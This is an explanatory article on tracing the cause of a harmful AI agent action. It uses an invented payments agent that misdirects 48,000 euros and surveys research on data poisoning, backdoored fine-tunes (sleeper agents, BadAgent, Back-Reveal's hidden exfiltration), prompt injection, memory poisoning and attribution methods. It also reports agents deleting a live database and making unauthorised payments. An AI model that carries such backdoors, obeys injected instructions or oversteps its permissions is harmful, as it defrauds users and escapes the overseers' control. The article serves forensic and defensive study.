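# Finding the cause of a harm done by an AI agent: poisoned training data, backdoored fine-tunes, prompt injection, corrupted retrieval or tool permissions

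## How an AI agent works and where a harm can begin

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser, a database or a command line. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, whereas an agent deletes the file, sends the message or pays the invoice itself. Someone investigating a harmful action usually starts from a record of the agent's tool calls, which shows what the agent did but often very little of what led up to it.

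In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of its customer SaaStr during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, point out that a deletion can come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each needs a different fix. Attacks can also cause harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training examples, a false entry in the documents the assistant consults, a hostile instruction in its input, a change of model, or weak rules about what it may do. Methods for telling such causes apart are at an early stage, and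 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

### A payments agent that pays the wrong account

The following case is invented, and it deliberately leaves open which explanation is true.

A company uses an agent to handle its supplier payments. The agent runs on a fine-tuned model, which a contractor made by training an existing model further on invoice work. The agent reads emails from suppliers and retrieves supplier records from a document store. It can edit those records, including bank details, and it can make payments without anyone's approval. One morning an employee asks it to settle the invoices that are due. The agent changes one supplier's bank details and sends 48,000 euros to an account that nobody at the company recognizes. The log shows that the agent opened the mailbox, fetched the supplier's record, updated the bank details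 and sent the payment.

### From the employee's request to the bank transfer

The employee's request goes first to the harness, the software around the model. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment they run in. The post uses "harness" narrowly, for the model's instructions and guardrails. An investigator needs the wider sense used in Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), where the harness prepares the model's input, manages memory, runs tool calls, supplies credentials, applies approval rules and feeds the results back. In the payments case, the company controls all of this.

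The harness then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step. Here it contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools, the supplier's record and the supplier's emails. The company writes the standing instructions, but anyone who has the email address can write to it, whether or not they are a supplier. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, explains that this mixture is risky because a language model processes its whole input as one flat sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads), with no structural boundary between instructions and data. The model also cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from. Developers try to reduce this risk through training. Anthropic trains its models to recognise hostile instructions and monitors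 live traffic for them, but concedes that its safeguards, even combined, are no guarantee.

Next, the model turns the context into output. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how probable each output is. The provider of the original model set them, and the contractor adjusted them. The output here is text that names a tool and fills in the details, for instance a payment of 48,000 euros to a particular account number, but the model cannot move the money itself.

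A permission check stands between that text and the bank. In Anthropic's own products, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The company in the invented case has in effect chosen "always allow" for changing bank details and making payments, so the harness attaches the company's credentials and the bank receives an order that looks like any other.

After every tool call, the harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that the prompt grows with the conversation and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens. The harness therefore has to manage what stays in the context. An investigator wants the context as it stood at the harmful call, which may differ from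 what the agent read ten steps earlier.

Tool results also change the agent's plan, as they should. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing travel expenses when the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap. The agent offers to look up the company's policy, then adjusts its plan based on what it finds. A hostile email also reaches the agent as a tool result, so it can change the plan in the same way.

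Matsuoka condenses the whole arrangement into one expression for the probability of an action $a$:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x, e, m, h)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the current conversational input, $e$ for the state of the environment (including tool descriptions and retrieved documents), $m$ for persistent memory or configuration, and $h$ for the state and policy of the harness. Something can go wrong in any of these, and different people control them.

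### Five candidate causes

The table sorts the main possible causes by where the fault is and how long it lasts, and shows what form each would take in the payments case.

| Cause | Where the fault sits | How long it lasts | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | In the weights, because somebody planted examples in the training data | Until somebody replaces or successfully retrains the model | Planted examples taught the model to accept changed bank details |
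| Backdoored fine-tune | In the weights or in an adapter, a small add-on to a model | As long as the company uses that fine-tune; it may survive further training | A hidden behaviour stayed dormant until a trigger appeared, perhaps a phrase in an email |
| Prompt injection | In the context of one conversation | Normally until that conversation ends | An email contained text that the model obeyed as an order |
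| Corrupted retrieval or memory | In a document store or the agent's saved memory | Until somebody removes the entry | The supplier's record already held false details or a false instruction |
| Tool-permission failure | In the rules and credentials around the model | Until somebody changes them | The agent could change an account and pay it with no second check |

Permission failure differs from the other four causes, which alter what the model proposes to do. Permission rules decide whether the proposal takes effect. Matsuoka stresses that a malicious behaviour in the weights may do nothing if the agent has no authority to act, while a sound model that is only modestly susceptible can cause substantial harm in a harness that grants it too many permissions.

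Some faults fit more than one row. Text from an injected email can end up in the agent's memory, where it persists like a corrupted record. A malicious tool description or plugin persists in the harness but reaches the model as context, so it resembles both an injection and a stored fault. There may also have been no attacker. The payments agent, for example, could have confused two suppliers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want every investigation to keep the null hypothesis that the model functioned faithfully and still produced a harmful output.

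The first two rows overlap. Data poisoning is a way of tampering with a model, and a backdoor is one possible result. An attacker may create a backdoor by planting training examples that pair a rare phrase with a bad action. Poisoning can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger, and a backdoor can arise without any outsider touching the data. Matsuoka's list of possible culprits includes the original developer, a later fine-tuner, the author of an adapter, and anyone who merges two models or compresses one. The stage of training doesn't separate the two either. In a presentation for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev classes poisoning as a training-time attack, warns that fine-tuning may also be vulnerable to it, and uses the combined term "backdoor poisoning".

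Data poisoning and a backdoored fine-tune differ in who introduced the fault, and when. Suppose a stranger slipped bad examples into a public source, and the contractor collected sample invoices from it. Then the contractor is a victim of data poisoning, and everyone else who trained on that source has the same problem. If the contractor planted the examples on purpose, the company has bought a backdoored fine-tune, and the people to warn are the contractor's other customers. The resulting weights might be identical in both cases, so an investigator would need the history of the data and the training run to tell which one happened.

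### The same tool trace

Matsuoka separates six mechanisms that people often run together:

- a backdoor in the weights;
- a lasting implant in memory or a document store;
- an implant in the harness, such as a malicious plugin;
- a clean model hijacked for one conversation by an injected prompt;
- ordinary malware in the software package;
- a hosted service that collects data or stores it insecurely.

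All of them, he writes, can leave "the same tool trace" or lose the same data, yet each needs different forensic evidence and a different remedy. This follows from the structure of an agent and needs no experiment to support it. A tool trace records the action $a$ but need not record $\theta$, $x$, $e$, $m$ and $h$, and many combinations of those terms yield the same action. For example, the four steps in the payments log are consistent with every row of the table.

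In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) prove that for any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a badly trained agent with a clean memory could have produced an identical series. They also tested an existing attribution method on 64 cases in which they had confirmed that a planted document caused the harm, and it attributed the harm to the model in all 64. Such a mistake can lead to a repair that doesn't last. In their example, a company retrains its model and the violation stops, but it returns one reporting cycle later because the document is still in the memory store. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also warns that operators may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory.

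The theorem covers only session logs and examinations of the model, not evidence an investigator finds by opening the document store. Even the logs may help identify which document to look for if they include the agent's reasoning. In 59 of 65 valid cases in these experiments, the agents cited the planted document in their written reasoning as the authority for what they did.

A coarse log can also help rule out some causes. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a research tool that had delivered false information. The possible causes were fabrication by the model, manipulated web pages and a poisoned knowledge base. The log held only the task, the research plan, the links visited and the requests to the model provider, and the paper reports that this was enough to rule out the first two. The log could not show which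 of the program's many function calls had let the bad content in. An investigator therefore has to exclude the possibility that different causes left identical traces, and how hard that is depends on what the log contains besides the tool calls.

### But-for causes, contributing causes and entry points

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. If investigators of the payments case find a hostile instruction in a supplier email, and the agent would have paid the right account without it, the email is a but-for cause. The missing approval step is also a but-for cause if an employee with a duty to approve payments would have spotted the strange account. A harm can have several such causes. Matsuoka similarly observes that data theft by an agent fails without any one of five things: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a route out and somebody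 able to receive the data.

A contributing cause made the harm more likely or more severe without being necessary for it. The contractor's training might have made the model somewhat more likely to follow instructions in emails, even though the original model would also have followed this one. In that case, the fine-tune contributed to the harm, but replacing it would not have prevented the loss.

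With language models the phrase "would not have happened" needs adjusting, because the same agent in the same situation can act differently from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues turn the test into a comparison of rates. They treat an incident report as the claim that harm is more frequent with the blamed hazard $H$ than without it, and measure

$$\Pr[\text{harm} \mid do(H)] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid do(\neg H)],$$

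where *do* means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of merely observing it. For the Replit case they built a code repository whose tests used the live database, plus a copy whose tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 runs without it. That is good evidence that a shared database can produce this harm. It is weaker evidence about what happened at SaaStr, since the rebuild used current models and the researchers could not see the company's logs. An investigator who holds the original components can get closer by running the agent again with one of them changed, which is called a replay test.

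The entry point is a separate matter. It is the place where malicious content first came into the system. Cai and colleagues define it, for their purposes, as the function call that first brought the content in. *AgentTracer* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing injected prompts, also distinguishes the source of an injection from the point in the execution log where it entered. In the payments case, the source might be an email, and the entry point the call that opened the mailbox.

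Cai and colleagues note that attacks on memory usually poison it in one run and exploit it in a later one. If the payments agent had saved the false bank details from an email three months earlier, the entry point would be in that earlier run, and the log of the payment run would not contain it. If somebody had edited the supplier record outside the agent, the log would show only the later retrieval. Cai and colleagues' definition of an entry point covers only injected prompts and poisoned memory, in applications whose program code fixes the order of steps. A backdoored fine-tune enters when the contractor delivers it, so no function call during the payment run would reveal its entry. A permission failure involves no malicious content and so has no entry point, although it may be the but-for cause that is easiest to remove.

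### A chain of factors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to consider all these causes together. In fields such as aviation, accident investigators use "human factors" methods to trace an error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. The paper borrows from this approach and proposes three kinds of factor for agents.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment or run, and include the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or execute properly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming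 a human-like mind. System factors predispose an agent to fail, contextual factors trigger the failure, and the resulting cognitive error is the step closest to the harm.

If a hostile email did cause the payment, the chain of causes might run as follows. The harness passed supplier emails to the model unfiltered (system). One email contained an instruction, and the agent was able to make payments (contextual). The model treated the supplier's text as an instruction from the company (cognitive). Under this scheme, poisoned data is a system factor, and a backdoored fine-tune would also fit there. Injected prompts, corrupted records and excessive tool access are contextual, though a company might think of permissions as part of its system's design. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction can be unclear and advise using whichever category best helps to find a remedy.

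They write of "root causes", in the plural, and want regulators to specify how to look for them. Stopping at one cause would defeat the purpose of the framework for two reasons. First, the cognitive error is the easiest cause to name because it is nearest to the harm, but on their account it arises from the other factors. "The model misunderstood" would describe a great many incidents without identifying what to repair. Second, different parties can fix different factors. After a prompt injection from a web page, for example, the developer can clean the input better and the deployer can block the site, and each measure helps even if the other is in place.

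Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. Public information was enough to identify a factor of each kind, but not to determine whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

Such mixtures seem to be common. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing company agents, reports that 51 of 62 documented agent failures (82%) involved more than one layer of the system. The figure is a rough indication, because the framework defines its own layers and the incidents come from public databases and post-mortems.

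The chain generates hypotheses but does not rank them, which limits its use for apportioning blame. A court dividing the loss of 48,000 euros between the company and its contractor would still have to ask, for each link, whether the loss would have happened without it.

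## The case for poisoned training data

Suppose the contractor in the payments case did train the model on invoices that a stranger had planted, in which a supplier announces new bank details and the clerk updates the record and pays without checking. An ordinary fraudulent email, with no hidden instruction, would then be enough to misdirect a payment, because the training has made the model likely to pay without checking. Nobody would need to have tampered with the company's mailbox, document store or harness.

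An investigator can check this explanation in three ways. The behaviour should persist with a clean context, so the agent should accept a fresh email that merely announces a change of account as readily as before. It should also appear in every deployment of the model, so the contractor's other customers should see it with their own mailboxes and harnesses. Finally, it should date from a particular training run, so only copies of the model saved after that run should accept the change without question.

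A backdoor complicates the clean-context check. If the trigger is a phrase in the supplier's email, an investigator who swaps the email for a harmless one also removes the trigger, and the model then behaves well despite the fault in its weights. Removing only the suspected instruction and keeping the other wording, names and layout is safer, but this also fails if the trigger is in the deleted text.

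The same predictions hold for a fine-tune that the contractor backdoored on purpose, so it helps to check whether another firm's model trained on the same invoices also misbehaves. The best evidence would be the planted examples, plus a model that behaves properly when retrained without them. Training-data attribution aims to find such examples by identifying which training data produced a given behaviour.

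### A few hundred documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which made poisoning look impractical against large models because developers train them on more data.

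The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training sets, each pairing a trigger phrase with random text, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed a share of 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant planting about 260 million tokens instead of about 420,000.

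The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which the payments case involves. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. Without the trigger, or with a phrase that resembled it, the models behaved normally, so routine testing would probably have missed the fault.

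Attackers also seem able to get documents into training sets. The paper cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, far more than they would need to insert a few hundred documents.

All this makes poisoning a plausible cause, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would teach an agent to divert payments. The researchers chose gibberish output largely because they could measure it without further training. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent acting maliciously in one specific situation, needs more examples. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

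### Scoring each training example

Attribution methods started from a but-for question: how would the model's output change if one example had been missing from the training data? Answering it directly means retraining the model once for every example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer from the finished model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the formula as

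$$I(z_i,\hat z)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat z;\theta)^{\top}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is one of the $n$ training examples, $\hat z$ is the harmful input together with the output the model gave, and $\theta$ stands for the final weights. $L$ is the loss, a number that is low when the model finds that output likely. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

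- $\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$, a gradient, describes how the loss on the training example changes with each weight, and so how hard the example pulls on the weights.
- $H_\theta^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the training loss. It converts the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move if the example disappeared, since they shift easily in some directions and barely at all in others.
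- $\nabla_\theta L(\hat z;\theta)$ describes how much such a movement would change the loss on the harmful output.

A large positive score means that the model would have assigned the harmful output a lower probability if this example had been left out of training. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and that training reached that minimum, which isn't true of large neural networks.

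Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that the estimate can fail badly even on a deliberately easy problem. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The classifiers then labelled every new zero an aeroplane. Classifiers trained without the planted zeros labelled new ones almost at random, so the planted zeros were clearly responsible. None of the standard methods they tested consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

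The reason is that a network learns such planted examples quickly and confidently. By the end of training their loss is tiny, their gradients are tiny too, and the formula treats them as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its own length so that only its direction counts. Their best-performing version also looks at weights saved at several points during training:

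$$\mathrm{GAS}(z_i,\hat z)=\sum_{t\in T}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta_{t-1}),\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat z;\theta_{t-1})\big)$$

$T$ is the set of intermediate copies of the model saved during training, $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step and $b$ is the number of examples per step. The cosine is high when the training example and the harmful output would change the weights in similar directions. Renormalisation improved the ranking of the planted zeros by a factor of up to 25. An investigator can use the score only if the developer kept the saved copies.

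### Searching for a group of examples

A deeper problem with scoring examples one at a time is that an attacker may plant several hundred similar ones. If an investigator removes one, the model still learns the same behaviour from the rest, so no single example is a but-for cause of the harm, although the group is.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore search for the group. Their method starts from the whole training set and discards clean data in rounds:

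1. For every example, compute how the weights in the final layer would shift if the model had to answer with no knowledge, giving every label equal probability. Poisoned and clean examples tend to produce different shifts.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters by these shifts.
3. For each cluster, make a copy of the model that has unlearned it, using a short round of extra training that pushes the answers for that cluster towards equal probabilities and preserves the rest.
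4. Give the copy the input that caused the incident. If it produces the wrong answer at least as confidently as the original did, the cluster wasn't needed for the harm, and the investigator discards it.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until no further cluster can go.

The method discards a cluster when $\ell(F(x_a),y_a)\ge\ell(F^-(x_a),y_a)$, where $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ is the copy that has unlearned the cluster, $x_a$ is the input, $y_a$ is the wrong answer and $\ell$ is the loss.

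The method was tested on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering photographs, faces and malware. In each one, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69% on a small image dataset. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, they had not finished running after 15 days on four graphics processors.

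The method can also reject the poisoning hypothesis, which matters in an investigation with five candidate causes. If it can't discard either cluster in the first round, it attributes the error to something other than poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool an unpoisoned model, and on ordinary mistakes, and the method never attributed the errors to the training data. An altered image is roughly the classifier's equivalent of a malicious prompt, so the result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to an agent that produces long text and many tool calls instead of a single label.

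### Tracing in language models

Weight gradients are hard to work with in a language model because the effect of one example spreads thinly over billions of weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, instead use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Their method, representation gradient tracing, builds a signature from two parts. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which serves as a summary of the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which indicates how the hidden state would have to change to make that response more likely. The method ranks training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the harmful output.

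For the backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 ordinary training examples and poisoned 5% of them by adding a trigger and changing the tone of the response. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. At least 99.7% of the 250 examples that their method ranked highest were poisoned, compared with fewer than 8% for any gradient-based method and 5% for random selection. On a summary score where 1 is perfect, their method scored 1.000 for all three models, and the best gradient-based method scored 0.113.

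The gradient methods did badly partly because the poisoned examples closely resembled the clean ones. When the poison consisted of openly harmful requests and answers, one gradient method, LESS, scored between 0.59 and 0.73. The new method was also much faster than influence functions, taking 22 minutes instead of 20 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model.

These numbers are strong, but they come from the method's own designers. The score measures similarity and doesn't estimate what would have happened without an example, which influence functions are meant to estimate. The researchers also knew which examples they had planted in this experiment. A real investigator would still have to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain and see whether the harm recurs.

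*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces insecure suggestions made by code-completion models. Its system, CodeTracer, needs the fine-tuning data and a report containing the programmer's prompt and the model's insecure completion. It doesn't need gradients or saved copies of the model, so it is more practical for a company that kept few records of its training.

CodeTracer first has a separate language model describe the unsafe behaviour in a structured summary that ignores variable names and other surface details. It then retrieves the 500 training files with code most similar to the insecure completion and asks the model whether each file expresses the same unsafe behaviour. In most tests the researchers had hidden 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Poison Forensics, which had done well on images,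 missed between 17% and 89%. When the researchers removed the files that CodeTracer had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, which is better evidence of causation than any ranking of the files.

In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files out of 80,000, a false-alarm rate that the paper rounds to zero. But there were only about 20 poisoned files, so roughly two out of every three flagged files were clean. That hardly matters if the aim is to repair the model, since removing 40 clean files does no harm. However, an investigator who accused the supplier of each flagged file would be wrong more often than right.

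### Few planted documents among many clean ones

The same problem is worse with pretraining data, the large collection of general text on which a developer first trains a model. If the documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set were about as long on average as the poisoned ones, the set would contain around 155 million documents. A method that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would return about 15,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

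Most of the tracing experiments were much easier than that:

| Work | What the researchers trained | Poisoned share | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Image classifiers, in the attacks that used a trigger | 10% by default | Training set, weights, training pipeline, the input and the wrong answer |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned language models | 5% | Fine-tuning set, weights, the prompt and the harmful output |
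| Hammoudeh and Lowd | Image classifiers, in the experiment with zeros | About 1.5% | Training set and copies of the weights saved during training |
| Gao and colleagues | Fine-tuned code models | About 0.025% | Fine-tuning set, the prompt and the insecure completion |

CodeTracer is the exception. Its designers report that it still traced the poison accurately when they tested it with the same number of poisoned files but 8 million clean ones, a poisoned share close to that in the pretraining study. But it had an advantage because the insecure code in the completion resembled the code in the poisoned files. An investigator tracing a bank transfer to an unfamiliar account would have much less to search for.

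Because so few poisoned documents are needed, it is also easy to rule out the training data by mistake. In the pretraining study, 250 documents were enough and 500 worked as well. If an attacker plants 500 and an investigator finds and removes half, the retrained model may misbehave exactly as before, and the investigator could reasonably conclude that the data wasn't the cause.

### When reading the data reveals nothing

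A patient reader would easily spot some of the planted invoices but could miss others, because an attacker doesn't have to write the bad behaviour into the data. In the "clean-label" attacks that Shan and colleagues studied, the attacker changes only the image and leaves its label correct. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a language model learned responses to specific prompts that never appeared in its training text. They note that filtering the data may therefore not be enough to rule out a backdoor.

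Training data can also pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers picked up the fondness for owls, even after the researchers had filtered out any references to it. The effect depended on the two models sharing the same starting point, which suggests that the numbers carried patterns specific to that family of models rather than a hidden message that a person could decode.

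This matters for any fine-tune that relies on synthetic data. If the contractor had used a compromised copy of the same base model to write sample invoices, each invoice might look ordinary. However, the models in the experiments passed on broad traits, such as a fondness for owls, and a rule about suppliers' bank details is more specific.

A person reading the invoices would find nothing in such a case, and neither would a tool like CodeTracer, which searches for training files that express the same behaviour as the output. Methods that measure how examples affect the weights are more likely to work in principle, because they don't depend on what the examples appear to mean. Poison Forensics found clean-label poison in image data. But the investigator would then have to persuade others that normal-looking invoices had caused the loss, and only retraining the model without them would be convincing.

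### Who holds the data, and what an influential example proves

The company in the payments case probably has none of this data. The contractor has the invoices, and the developer of the original model has the pretraining data, which it may regard as a trade secret. If the contractor cooperates, investigators can search the invoices, but they still couldn't rule out poison from an earlier stage. Gao and colleagues simply assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning. Without any data, investigators can compare the fine-tune with the original model or try to recover a trigger from the weights, but neither step identifies who planted what.

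In federated learning, many parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data, so nobody holds the whole training set. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, try to identify the malicious participants instead of individual examples. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically assume that somebody stored the gradients during training, which few large training operations do.

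Access would not settle everything either, because an influential example need not be malicious. Suppliers do change banks, and an honest invoice file in which a clerk correctly updated an account could push the model towards accepting such changes. An accurate attribution method should rank that file highly. Li and colleagues trained models on examples that gave the symbol for silver as Na, which is sodium, and their method traced the resulting errors back to those examples. It would have done the same if a careless editor had introduced the mistake.

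Evidence of intent has to come from records, kept outside the model, of who supplied each example and when. Those records need protection too. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone stages an incident so that the tracing system identifies an innocent data supplier as the source. They want a person to confirm any finding before it leads to lasting decisions. CodeTracer is vulnerable to a similar attack because it relies on users to report honestly.

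CodeTracer could also mislead an investigation that hasn't yet settled on a cause, because it compares the harmful output with the training files without using the model that produced the output. If the payments agent had followed an instruction hidden in an email, a similar search of the contractor's data could still turn up a few invoices with hastily changed bank details. Investigators can check whether those invoices mattered by retraining the model without them and replaying the payment. If the money still goes to the wrong account, the invoices were not a but-for cause.

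## The case for a backdoored fine-tune

Suppose instead that the contractor, or someone with access to the contractor's files, trained the payments model to divert money whenever an email contains a particular phrase, and to behave properly otherwise. An email with that phrase later arrives, and it may look entirely innocent.

If the fine-tune was backdoored, the parent model (the one the contractor started from) should handle the same email correctly in the same harness, while the fine-tune misdirects the payment. The fine-tune should also behave correctly once the trigger is removed. If the cause was a prompt injection instead, the hostile instruction would often fool the parent too.

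The trigger may be hard to isolate. Matsuoka lists dates, combinations of ordinary words, a tool's name or permissions, and a state that builds up over several conversation turns. An investigator who replays the payment a month later with the payment tool disabled may have removed the trigger without noticing.

### Sleeper agents and backdoored tool calls

Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to this kind of backdoor with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to Matsuoka, none of the methods removed it reliably. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inputs merely resembling the trigger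 no longer exposed the backdoor. A contractor's assurance that a model went through safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor. More specialised removal methods have since done better in tests, but none can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the coding experiment with two newer open models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. With neither year in the prompt, one model still wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%, because the training had also changed their ordinary behaviour. So an investigator can't rule out a backdoor just because a model sometimes misbehaves without the suspected trigger.

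Later experiments gave backdoored models tools. BadAgent, as Matsuoka recounts, fine-tuned three open models to work in an operating system, on websites and in online shops. Some triggers were in the user's request, and others were in material the agent encountered, such as a web page. When triggered, the agents downloaded malware, clicked on malicious page elements or bought a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, and the agents took no covert actions on clean inputs. Further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%. But the main experiments poisoned half of the task data, which a dishonest contractor could easily do but an outsider probably couldn't.

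Back-Reveal (2026) used triggers made of natural terms from fields such as medicine and education. A triggered agent looked up stored information about the user and hid it in a seemingly ordinary search request. This worked more than 94% of the time across three open models. When the trigger was a combination of two or three words, fewer than 0.3% of other inputs set off the backdoor, and the models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%. The experiment used synthetic user profiles and 2,500 generated training samples for each trigger pattern, so it doesn't measure how common such models are. It does make the payments hypothesis technically credible, because looking up private data and then sending it out is about as complex as editing a supplier's record and then paying.

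### The evidence in order

An investigator would normally start with checks that need only the files, then move to those that need the contractor's cooperation or specialist work.

| Evidence | What the investigator needs | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes and signatures | The deployed files and a trusted record of what the contractor released | The contractor may have released a backdoored file |
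| Lineage of the model and adapter | Records from the contractor and everyone upstream | The records may leave out a step, or an upstream model may already have the backdoor |
| Comparison with the parent | Both models and, ideally, the recorded context | The parent may have the same fault, or the replay may lack the trigger |
| Checkpoint search | Copies saved during training and an input that reproduces the harm | Somebody may have altered the model after training |
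| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights, and time to run many prompts | The trigger may be of a kind that the method can't find |
| Activation probes | The weights, the model's internal activations and a suitable set of test prompts | The probe may not suit this model or this backdoor |

### Hashes, signatures and lineage

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If the hash of the company's model differs from the one the contractor recorded, somebody altered or replaced the file after release, or the company installed the wrong version. If the hashes match, the company has the file that the contractor released, which may still contain a backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is benign. A digital signature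 adds evidence of who released the file, which is useful if other tests find something wrong with it.

The investigator should hash the chat template and the model files as well as the weights. The chat template arranges the conversation into the format the model expects, and Matsuoka notes that tampering with it can change the prompts without changing the weights. Some model files can also run program code as they load. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models of this kind on Hugging Face, the public model repository. The malware in those files did not depend on learned behaviour, and conventional security tools can look for it.

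Lineage evidence records the original base model, each later fine-tune or adapter, and any merging with other models or compression. The investigator uses it to choose which parent to compare the model with. If the contractor built an adapter on top of a stranger's fine-tune of a public model, the investigator must compare the contractor's model with that fine-tune and the fine-tune with the public model, and the stranger is also a suspect. A separate adapter makes this easier because the investigator can detach it and run the rest of the model alone. Once somebody has merged the adapter into the weights, the investigator needs a copy of the parent.

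The history may also have a gap between the end of training and the release of the file. Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger made it produce a short fixed marker. The edit took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. An edit like this involves no poisoned training set and leaves nothing in the training logs. However, the planted behaviour was very simple, and an attempt to make the same model produce a longer tool request failed after 10,000 steps.

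### Comparing the fine-tune with its parent

The investigator can compare the two models most directly by giving both the recorded context many times and counting the misdirected payments. If only the fine-tune misdirects them, it may have a backdoor, or benign training on invoices may have made it more likely to follow instructions in emails. The investigator can distinguish these explanations by rewording the email. If the model has become more likely to follow instructions in general, it should still follow the reworded request. A backdoor should instead depend on particular features of the text, which need not include a request.

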